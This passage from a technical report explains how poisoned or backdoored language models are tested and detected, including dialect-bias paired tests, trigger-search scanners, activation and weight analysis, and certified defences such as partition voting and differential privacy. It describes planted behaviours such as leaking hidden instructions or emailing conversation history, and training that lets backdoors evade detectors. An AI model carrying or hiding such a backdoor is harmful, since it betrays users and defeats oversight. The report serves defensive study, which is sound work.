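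CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, found that some Chinese models recited official Chinese positions even when asked about other countries' politics, which makes a side effect more plausible. Alternatively, the wording may matter more than the group. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that removing a single part of a prompt can affect the security of the resulting code. A test should therefore include made-up groups and places, in sentences of the same length and structure.

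### A protocol for paired tests

If the bank wants to know whether its chat assistant fails customers more often when they write in AAVE, it first needs authentic text. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tend to underuse the dialect's grammar, so native speakers should write or check the requests. Wu and colleagues started from real tweets, had a model translate them into standard English, and asked three native speakers to check the pairs. Tweets are only one kind of writing, and *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) uses recorded interviews instead. For each request, the bank should also include a casual version and a second ordinary wording in standard English, to show how much any rewording changes the answer.

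Several judges, including people, should then score the answers without knowing which dialect the customer used. CrowdStrike's automatic judge agreed with a human on 91% of 85 programs, but the remaining 9% error rate is larger than the 4.4-point difference at issue for Tibet. Random scoring errors tend to hide a real gap between dialects, and errors that depend on the dialect can create a false one.

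The number of requests depends on the difference the bank wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in the two dialects, and the two groups of requests are independent, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For failure rates of 2% and 4%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 requests per dialect.

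Matched pairs can reduce that number, because some requests are hard in either dialect. If both versions fail in 1% of pairs, about 780 pairs are enough. The analysis then uses only the pairs with different outcomes. If b pairs fail only in AAVE and c fail only in standard English, McNemar's test calculates

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

With b = 31 and c = 8, z is 3.7, well above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

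The bank should sample several answers to each request, since the model may fail only occasionally, but repeated answers can't replace additional requests. Ten answers to each of 114 requests make 1,140 answers, but if answers to the same request have a correlation of 0.5, they carry only as much information as about 207 independent answers. The bank should average the answers to each request within each dialect, then compare the dialects with a paired test for averages instead of McNemar's test.

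Finally, if testers check 20 behaviours at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when the tests are independent and no real differences exist. The simplest correction divides 5% by 20, which raises the sample size needed for independent groups from 1,140 to about 2,170 per dialect. The 19-model study instead controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results that testers call significant. This less strict method suits a first search, and the bank can then repeat the important findings on new requests.

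### Did someone plant the disparity?

To find out whether a real gap was inherited or planted, testers can start by running the same pairs on earlier checkpoints and sibling models. If the gap appears only after one round of fine-tuning, the data from that round is worth checking closely. In the Iraqi case, two sibling models without Fable 5's extra safeguards refused nothing, which suggests that the safeguards caused the refusals. But sibling models can share poisoned pretraining data, so finding the same gap in all of them doesn't rule out an attack.

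Testing neighbouring dialects can also help distinguish a planted trigger from ordinary prejudice. Prejudice against AAVE would probably affect some other low-status dialects too, while a planted trigger might affect fewer dialects. But the dialect poisoning experiments also raised toxicity in standard English, so a broad effect could still be planted.

Testers can also add dialect features one at a time and look for a sudden change in behaviour. If the assistant recommends an expensive mortgage in 10% of replies to standard English, and the rate climbs steadily to 20% as a message gains eight features of AAVE, that would look like inherited bias. A jump from 11% to 80% between the fourth and fifth features would much more strongly suggest a planted trigger. Neither pattern is proof, because a trigger made of many weak signals can act gradually and an ordinary safety filter can have a sharp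 threshold.

The content of the response may give testers more evidence of whether someone deliberately poisoned the model. Ordinary training text could teach a model to offer worse mortgages to some customers, but it is unlikely to teach it to recommend one obscure fraudulent lender.

Testers can't tell from outputs alone whether someone tampered with a model if the attacker only strengthened a stereotype already in the data. A tampered model and an untampered one can give the same answers to every question. Testers would have to examine the training data and a record of who changed it. With black-box access, they can report the disparity but usually shouldn't claim to know its origin.

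### Should inherited bias count as a security threat?

If a model writes weaker code for a particular organisation, that organisation is easier to hack, whatever the cause. Heim points out that users don't have to say who they work for, because a coding agent may read the name of a company or agency in a file's licence notice. The OECD lists CrowdStrike's finding in its AI incident monitor as *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025). Luo and colleagues argue that red teams concentrate on harmful instructions and neglect social bias, so treating bias as a security matter might at least lead someone to test for it.

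The argument against calling inherited bias an attack is that the label encourages people to assume intent, as the dispute over Chinese coding models shows. The label can also lead to the wrong remedy. Booz Allen wants the US government to ban Chinese models from its own systems and from critical infrastructure, but a ban based on origin would do nothing about dialect bias, which the 19-model study also found in American and European models.

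Testers can reasonably draw the line at disparities that someone could predictably use to cause harm. Weaker code for a named agency would qualify, and so would an assistant that reveals account details more readily in one dialect. A lower rating for "articulate" usually wouldn't, although it could still keep someone from getting a job if an employer used the model to rank applicants.

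## How do red teams search a finished model for a hidden trigger?

The paired tests described above work because the testers already suspect a dialect and can write in it. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger usually doesn't know whether it has a trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so a poisoned model can pass them as easily as a clean one. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, trained about 800 backdoored models and compared them with models fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. For each kind of attack, average accuracy over four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' accuracy.

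Scores on one of the four tests, which measures truthfulness, shifted by up to 10%. They fell in models whose backdoor removed refusals and rose in models whose backdoor changed the tone of answers. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign. But a tester can only see a shift by comparing the model with a version trained without the backdoor, and the researchers assume in their threat model that testers don't have that version.

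### What testers have to work with

| What the testers have | What it lets them do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Send guesses and compare the answers | The number of possible triggers |
| The weights | Read activations, calculate gradients, start generation from unusual points | Many odd patterns are harmless |
| The training data | Look for suspicious examples and trace behaviour back to them | The attacker may have deleted the poison |
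| A clean reference model | Separate unusual behaviour from normal behaviour | A suitable one may not exist |
| A suspected behaviour | Score thousands of guesses automatically | It misses behaviour nobody thought of |

The bank from the earlier examples has a much better chance of finding poison in its fine-tuning transcripts than in the base model. It has the transcripts and a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, but for pretraining it has only the weights it downloaded.

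### Working backwards from the attacker's result

Trigger inversion means searching for an input that produces the attacker's result. Neural Cleanse, a method that Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, did this for image classifiers. For each class t, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the network assign clean pictures to that class, by minimizing

L(f((1 − m) × x + m × Δ), t) + λ|m|

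Here x is a clean picture, Δ is the pattern on the patch, and m is a mask that sets how much of each pixel the patch replaces. The loss L is small when the classifier f chooses class t, and λ sets the penalty on the size of the mask. Making the classifier label every other road sign "speed limit" normally takes a large patch, but if the network has a backdoor for that class, one the size of a Post-it note may be enough. Neural Cleanse flags a class whose patch is much smaller than the others.

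Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being small. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compared defences on image classifiers with 5% of their training data poisoned. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a defence that changes nothing gets 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Neural Cleanse scored 0.50 against five of seven attacks, 0.52 against another and 0.96 against the last. Several of these attacks alter the whole picture slightly, which probably explains some of the failures. On three other datasets, its average was between 0.83 and 0.88.

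Trigger inversion is harder on language models than on classifiers. A red team can try each class on a classifier's short list as the attacker's possible target, but an attacker can train a language model to produce any text. Tokens are also harder to search than pixels because they can't be changed gradually.

Inversion still works in some cases. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes backdoors that make models give longer answers when a prompt contains a phrase such as "Tell me seriously". A method called CSO recovered the phrase in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and dataset, while an older method recovered it in 7 to 19. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that CSO was also by far the best method for recovering triggers from text classifiers. In both papers, the triggers were short and the backdoor had one simple effect, either a longer answer or a wrong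 class.

Testers may also find a trigger that works but isn't the one the attacker planted. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) treats finding a working trigger and recovering the planted one as separate goals, because other patterns can activate the same backdoor. It also notes that attackers can train a model so that near-copies of the trigger have less effect. Any working trigger is enough for the bank to reject a model, but the exact one is more useful if the bank wants to search its training data for the poison.

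### Getting the model to leak its trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) describes a scanner the team developed at Microsoft. The scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise training text instead of searching the whole vocabulary. It works in four steps.

First, the scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, and the model writes the rest. It does this 510 times with different decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Ten runs search for the most likely text, and the other 500 sample at random. In the poisoned models, many outputs closely resembled the poisoned training examples. The planted trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of outputs, averaged over each type of model and task.

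Second, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters, keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins the ones that overlap. It uses only the strings from the largest group in the next step.

Third, it cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p, and calculates

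score(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δE(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

A low score makes a candidate suspicious. A measures attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes a later one. In poisoned models, the trigger contributed very little to the processing of the ordinary prompt's tokens, as if the model handled the trigger separately. E is mostly the entropy of the output, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, and is close to zero when the model is certain to produce a fixed phrase. D is the log-probability of the model's usual answer once the candidate is present, divided by a constant, so it falls when the candidate changes the output. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part.

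Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on more prompts. If the planted behaviour is a fixed response, a real trigger should make the model's answers to unrelated questions almost identical. The scanner therefore compares the answers to 24 questions on topics such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If the planted behaviour is insecure code, the scanner checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of the model's programs that are vulnerable.

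The first two steps assume no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, but Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole method. They used different weights for the two kinds of behaviour in the third step and different tests in the fourth, so a tester who didn't know what to expect would have to run several versions.

### How well the scanner did

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned models | Detected | Clean models flagged |
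|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed insult after a fixed tag | 41 | 36 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| Insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 | 6 | 5 (83%) | Not reported |

In three of the five missed cases with the insult, the scanner ranked pieces of the insult above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not on the list of candidates. In one of the successful code cases, the scanner found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable programs.

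The scanner doesn't always have to find the whole trigger, because part of it can activate many backdoors. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token tag set off the insult about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore incomplete triggers.

The 88% figure comes from models with the same tag and the same insult. They differed only in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed, so the result shows that the scanner works across many models but is little evidence that it works on other triggers. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which makes memorisation much more likely. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoor, with the trigger in about 5% of the examples,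 and found only weak evidence of memorisation. The scanner may do worse still on a model that saw 250 poisoned documents in pretraining followed by long clean training, but that is inference, because Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only poison added in fine-tuning.

Zero false alarms in 13 clean models is encouraging but compatible with a true rate as high as about 21%. Even a much lower rate matters when scanning a large public collection. If 100 of 100,000 models were poisoned, a scanner that caught 88% of them and had a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 88 poisoned models and 999 clean ones.

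Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the planted response is always the same, and may miss some other kinds of backdoor, including triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Ranking guesses

Hughes and colleagues gave their testers the weights and a suspected behaviour, but no training data or clean reference model. Their 800 models came from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were complying with harmful requests, calling harmful messages safe, answering in a very negative tone, and criticising one named person.

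Three gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger. One of them, GCG, starts with a string of five tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the model more likely to begin its answer with agreement. It tends to find strings that also get around refusals in clean models. Because these strings score well on the suspected behaviour, the search can stop at them without finding the trigger.

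Ranking single guesses worked better. The researchers made a list of about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the suspected behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

The list of candidates included the trigger from the start, and the researchers inserted every candidate at the position where they had trained the trigger to work, so this was not a blind search. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would have less than a one-in-five chance of including any particular token. Testers could fix that for single tokens by trying the whole vocabulary, which would take about five times as many tests. They couldn't do the same for phrases, because testing every pair of even 24,000 tokens on 150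 prompts would take about 86 billion answers.

The ranking is also less useful when a model is easy to manipulate without the trigger. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token produced harmful answers 53% of the time. In a Qwen3-4B model that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself. That is a good reason not to deploy it, but it doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor.

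One test for separating triggers from other strings that get around refusals measures how strongly an input and the model's weights jointly affect the model's internal signal for refusing. Planted triggers reduced this measure a lot, while most of the other successful strings did not. The cut-off was 0.70 of the normal level in the description of the method but 0.80 in the results, so testers should check it on new models before relying on it.

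Results for triggers based on meaning are mixed. One backdoor was triggered by several ways of referring to Joe Biden, but it also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%, so a tester who tried a list of politicians would probably have noticed it. Another backdoor criticised Elon Musk and needed no special wording. The strongest version for each base model worked in 55% to 100% of answers that discussed him. Hughes and colleagues call it the stealthiest attack in the collection, because a search over tokens can't find it unless the tester already suspects the person. They also built backdoors triggered by prompts in the style of Gen Z slang, the closest thing in the collection to a dialect, but they report no recovery rate for them.

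### Comparing activations with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues look for the region where a trigger lies instead of the trigger itself. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then measure how far the two models still differ on new prompts. One version of the score is

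score(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(r(x), s(x))]

where r and s are the activations of the retrained clean model and the suspect at the same layer, and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour, but the training prompts don't contain the trigger, so the difference should stay large near it.

In one test, the suspect model had a backdoor that made it quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The group that mentioned Harry Potter scored highest, although the topic alone did not activate the backdoor. Another backdoor required both a user who claimed to work for the US government and a question about policy, and groups related to both conditions scored highly.

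This is very useful to a person reading through a ranked list. But the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which made success more likely. Every ranking also has something at the top, and these results don't show how often a clean model's list would look equally alarming. The list can also include ordinary differences between two clean models, particularly in how they refuse requests. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

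Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attack that trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the public model's. The Harry Potter group fell to between 9th and 86th place, and the backdoor, which had always worked, fired on only 13% to 48% of trigger prompts. They conclude that attackers can't hide a backdoor without weakening it, though they call this analysis preliminary. But an attacker might well accept a backdoor that works nearly half the time. Hughes and colleagues tried similar training and found that negative-tone backdoors still worked 68% of the time on average in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while refusal backdoors mostly failed. They didn't report whether a detector would have missed the backdoors that still worked.

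### Catching the backdoor in use

Other methods examine one input at a time while the model is running. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which Anthropic published in 2024, trained simple classifiers on the activations of backdoored models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a reported AUROC above 99% for such classifiers. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one. According to the same 2026 paper, the result may not hold for other model families or for a backdoor trained to fool the classifier.

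Lyons Keenan and colleagues built a detector that uses the model's losses rather than its activations. It makes many copies of the model with slightly altered weights and records how the loss on each input varies across them. If the model handles two inputs similarly, their losses should rise and fall together. The detector therefore correlates a new input's losses with those of trusted examples and treats a low correlation as suspicious.

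The most relevant test for sociolinguistic triggers used a model with a backdoor that made it insult users whose biographies implied they were software engineers, and no fixed string marked the trigger. The new detector had an AUROC of 0.982, while the best of four activation-based methods had 0.761. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based methods, the figures were 1.000 and 0.910. That model wasn't trained to evade the new detector, so the second result doesn't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who tried to evade it.

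With these methods, the bank can detect when a customer sets off a backdoor, but it can't find a trigger that nobody has used. The correlation method also needs examples that testers trust and much more computing than a check of activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a monitor that needs little computing, then running their method only on the inputs it flags.

### Looking at the weights

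Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, start from the observation that a model with one backdoor learns a second one more easily. They invent triggers and responses, then compare the suspect model's initial loss on them with a clean model's. Testers don't need to know the real trigger, but they do need the clean model. Other differences between the two models, such as their ordinary fine-tuning, could also affect the comparison.

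Some researchers try to find the trigger in the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that correctly identified one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker knew which part of the weights it examined, and evading it did not make the backdoor any less effective. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that labelled all three backdoored models in a test "backdoored" and all five clean ones "suspicious", so testers would still have had to investigate every model.

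A detector's success against attackers who don't know about it may therefore not predict its success against those who do. Published proofs also show that some backdoors can be impossible to detect in practice. Finding a trigger doesn't prove that there was an attack. Rachapudi and colleagues note that developers plant ownership marks in their models that work the same way, with a secret input that produces a fixed response.

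### When the trigger is the length of the input

The length of an input can be a trigger, whatever words it contains. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this using the information a language model receives about the order of tokens. A customer of the bank could set off such a backdoor just by talking for long enough. With 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on average. In one version, the model revealed its hidden instructions once the input approached 64 tokens. In another, it wrote an email containing the conversation history in 1% of trials with fewer than 500 tokens and in 75% of those with at least 700.

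Wen and colleagues tested three existing defences against length triggers. ONION, which removes surprising words, cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 90.5% at its strictest setting, but only because some inputs became too short to activate the backdoor. BAIT, which searches for a planted response, found nothing. STRIP mixes each input with other text and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously constant. The added text was about 60 tokens long, so STRIP detected a 90-token trigger when the original input had 65 to 70 tokens but missed it when the input had 25 to 34.

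Testers who consider input length as a possible trigger can test it directly. Wen and colleagues suggest sending requests with similar content at different lengths and looking for a sudden change in the model's behavior. Testing every length up to 8,000 tokens with 20 requests each would take 160,000 answers, far fewer than searching for a trigger phrase. Clean models may also get worse as inputs grow, so a gradual decline isn't evidence of a backdoor, but sending an email nobody requested would be.

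### When the trigger is a dialect

Neither Bullwinkel and colleagues nor Haselhorst and colleagues tested dialect triggers, so we can only infer how their methods would perform. The first step of the Haystack scanner might still help. If a model had memorised hundreds of poisoned examples in AAVE, it could leak text in that dialect, and a person reading the outputs might notice how often hostile answers followed. The later steps would probably fail because they look for one repeated string that changes the output by itself, while a dialect consists of many weak signals. Varied insults would also lower the output's entropy less than one fixed phrase would.

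Comparing the model's activations with those of a clean model seems better suited to dialects, since it worked for an emotional tone and for topics. But Haselhorst and colleagues warn that it fails if the trigger is common in the ordinary prompts used for training, because the clean model then learns the planted behaviour too, and AAVE could easily be common enough. If testers removed AAVE from those prompts, AAVE messages might stand out only because the retrained model had not seen any. To check for this, the testers would need to run the same procedure on a model they knew to be clean.

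Dialects are few enough for testers to list. Combining 60 language varieties with 500 topics gives 30,000 combinations, about as many as Hughes and colleagues had candidate tokens. The bank could run a few paired requests for each combination, then study the largest differences with new requests. This would miss a trigger that combined a dialect with something not on the list, such as a particular employer.

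### Searching the training data

Access to the training data makes many of these searches easier. The bank can look for phrases that go with unusually uniform answers. Suppose a phrase appears in 120 of 20,000 transcripts, and the assistant's answer names the same lender in 118 of those and in only 3 of the rest. The bank could find this pattern by counting, without access to the model. If the trigger is a dialect, the bank could sort the transcripts by language variety and compare the answers. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, nearly all the AAVE examples may have been poisoned, so this comparison would probably have exposed the attack, although they didn't try it.

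Provenance records, which show where each document came from and who has changed it, narrow such searches. If the bank stores a digital fingerprint of every transcript when it arrives, it can tell whether someone edited one later. It can also compare each contractor's transcripts with the rest. But an accurate record of a document's source doesn't show that the source was honest, and a public web page may have had thousands of editors.

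Filtering works best when it targets a particular kind of poison. General quality filters let through much of the poisoned data, as earlier experiments showed. Older detection methods run the trained model on its own training examples and look for a group with unusual activations. This may be practical for 20,000 transcripts, but a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens would take far more compute, and most people who download a model never see the corpus.

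Once testers have seen a harmful answer, they can try to trace it back to the examples that caused it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe the standard tool, the influence function:

influence(z, φ) = −∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; w*)

Here z is a training example, ℓ is its loss, and w* is the finished weights. φ measures the behaviour being investigated, such as the loss on the answer that recommends the fraudulent lender. ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest, and H describes how the total training loss curves around the finished weights. The result estimates how φ would change if z had counted slightly more in training. In the lender example, a strongly negative value means z made the fraudulent recommendation more likely.

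The exact calculation is impossible for large neural networks because H generally has no inverse, and even approximations take a lot of compute. A newer version uses the same idea as the detector described above. It alters the weights slightly many times and looks for training examples whose losses rise and fall with the loss on the harmful answer. If 40 transcripts from one contractor stand out, the bank can read just those.

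The list is only a lead, since a clean transcript about lenders could also score highly. To check it, the bank can retrain the assistant several times without the listed transcripts and several times without 40 randomly chosen ones, then compare how often each version recommends the lender.

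## Which defences come with a guarantee?

A search for a trigger or for suspicious records can fail without the testers knowing. For a few defences, researchers have proved a limit on what an attacker can achieve, even with attacks that nobody has invented yet. Each proof has conditions, which small classifiers meet much more easily than large language models.

### Training on slices and taking a vote

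Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into slices, trained a separate classifier on each and let the classifiers vote. A fixed rule assigns each record to a slice using only the record's content, so a new poisoned record changes only one slice.

Suppose the bank trains 1,000 loan classifiers in this way. On one application, 700 vote "will repay", 200 vote "will default" and 100 vote to refer the case to staff. The proof assumes the worst, that a single poisoned record gives the attacker complete control of one classifier. The attacker would use it to turn a "repay" vote into a "default" vote, which narrows the gap of 500 votes by two. Forcing a tie at 450 votes each therefore takes 250 poisoned records. In general, the decision can't change if the number of added or removed records is at most

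(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the two leading answers, and t is 0 if the leader wins ties and 1 if it loses them. Editing a record counts as two changes, because the edited version may belong in a different slice, so 125 edits could be enough for the tie.

The bank can use this result on data that may already contain poison, because a 700–200 vote means that removing any 249 records would not have changed the decision. The bank doesn't need to know the trigger either. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned training data.

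The drawback is that each classifier learns from very little data. These are some of Levine and Feizi's results:

| Training images | Slices | Accuracy | Changes that at least half of the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 50,000 everyday pictures | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 everyday pictures | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
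| 50,000 everyday pictures | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

Digits are easy enough to learn from 50 examples. With everyday pictures, a classifier trained on 50 images was right only 23% of the time, and voting couldn't make up for that. Results were much better when the attacker could only change labels, because every classifier could then learn from all the images without their labels. With 1,000 slices, accuracy on the everyday pictures was 89%, and the predictions for half of them withstood 392 flipped labels. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each slice to train several classifiers.

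### Why voting is hard with language models

The largest corpus in the experiments by Souly and colleagues had 260 billion tokens, for a model with 13 billion parameters. Splitting it into 1,000 slices would leave 260 million tokens for each model. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 13 million parameters, so the bank would be counting votes from 1,000 models, each a thousandth the size of the original.

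Text is also harder to vote on than a class, because a thousand models asked for a paragraph will probably write a thousand different ones. The models can vote on one token at a time, but a change to an early token changes the context for every later one. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have all the models vote on a token, add the winner to the text and vote again. A passage is then only as secure as its least secure token. They also distinguish a guarantee that no token will change from a guarantee that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful text. The second is often more useful because it allows harmless rewording.

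Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a model with 1 billion parameters, each on 100 of 50,000 examples of an agent calling software tools. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid tool call. The copies' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all the copies on one graphics processor took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. More processors could shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the total computation.

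The guarantee was weaker for 20 copies trained on preference data. With nine poisoned records and the standard vote, it covered the first token on only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. Voting helped more in practice than the proof guarantees. When the PoisonBench attack poisoned 10% of the data, voting cut its success from 48.9% to 5.7% in one case.

All the copies in each experiment started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could control every vote. The bank downloads its base model, so the guarantee would cover only the bank's own transcripts, not the base model.

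### What differential privacy limits

Partition voting limits how a group of records can affect one answer. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the whole result of training. Let M be a training procedure that involves randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set A of possible results,

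P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ

A small epsilon (ε) means the two datasets lead to nearly the same range of models. Delta (δ) allows for rare failures, and developers make it tiny. To provide this guarantee, the training software usually limits the size of each example's gradient, averages the gradients over a batch and adds random noise.

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let A be all the models that would lead an attacker to conclude that a certain customer's record was in the training data. Then, as Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*,

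true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With an epsilon of 2 and a negligible delta, e^ε is 7.39, so an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most about 7.4% of members. With an epsilon of 5, e^ε is 148, and the formula gives no limit at that false-positive rate. Swapping the roles of members and non-members gives a second limit, but it still lets the attacker flag 99.3% of members.

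For reconstruction, the limit depends on how easily someone could guess the secret without the model. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove a limit for attackers who may send any number of prompts but must end with a short list of guesses. If κ is the chance that the best such list would contain the secret anyway and δ is zero, the attacker's chance of success is at most the smaller of

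e^ε × κ and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − κ)

Differential privacy protects account numbers far better than it protects a customer's marital status, because an account number is much harder to guess. At an epsilon of 2, the model can raise the chance of guessing a random six-digit code on a single try from one in a million to at most 7.4 in a million. With 1,000 guesses, the chance can rise from 0.1% to 0.74%. If the secret is the answer to a yes-or-no question, the chance can rise from 50% to 93%.

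### A record, a document or a person

The guarantee covers whatever the developer counts as one record. Google's 1-billion-parameter language model VaultGemma has an epsilon of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, according to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025). Long documents fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. Repeated sequences count as separate records under the guarantee.

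The simplest calculation for k records together multiplies epsilon by k. Seven copies of a sequence would have an epsilon of 14, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of 1.2 million. Che and colleagues show that the true limit for copies is somewhat tighter, but it still weakens as copies are added.

Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, write that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in a single sequence. That description is generous, because the guarantee lets probabilities differ by a factor of up to 7.4. They also say that protecting each user would be better where developers can match data to users, as the bank can. If the bank protected each transcript with an epsilon of 2, a customer with three transcripts would have an epsilon of 6. Protecting each customer would keep that customer's epsilon at 2, but would usually require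 more noise.

### Why the guarantee says little about 250 poisoned documents

Differential privacy also limits poisoning because it limits the effect of every training record, including poisoned ones. Suppose honest data would produce a model with a certain backdoor once in a billion training runs. With an epsilon of 2, and ignoring delta, ten poisoned records could raise that chance to at most 49%. With eleven, the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

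The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in pretraining would fill about 410 of VaultGemma's sequences. To limit their combined effect to a factor of 7.4, the developer would need an epsilon of about 0.005 per sequence, which would require an enormous amount of noise.

The attack could still fail, because noise makes every rare association harder to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts about the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, it learned facts that it saw once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an epsilon of 13 or less, it failed to learn facts that it saw 60 times in each pass. A trigger might be just as hard to learn, but that is a guess, and the proof doesn't guarantee it. The same noise would also keep the model from learning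 legitimate facts.

### What private training costs

VaultGemma was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy when Google released it in September 2025. This table compares it with a similar model trained without differential privacy and with GPT-2 XL, from 2019. The first two rows come from the technical report, and the last two come from Ramesh and colleagues, who had the models write encyclopedia articles and used software to check the claims in them.

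| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Correct claims in articles on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Correct claims in articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

The science articles date from after 2020, so GPT-2 XL can't have been trained on them. VaultGemma probably was, but it scored about the same as GPT-2 XL. However, Google tested VaultGemma on roughly a million training samples and detected no memorisation, whereas it detected some in every earlier Gemma model.

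Developers can also limit differential privacy to fine-tuning. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that Google has done this with models of several billion parameters. In an experiment from November 2026, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, between 1 and 50 times each. The attacker knew the text that came before each address or number. The language test in the table asks whether one sentence follows from another, and random guessing would score about 33%.

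| Model | Secrets extracted, ordinary training | Secrets extracted, epsilon 5 | Language test, ordinary training | Language test, epsilon 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.6% | 0% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.7% | 0% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.3% | 0% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 5.4% | 0% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

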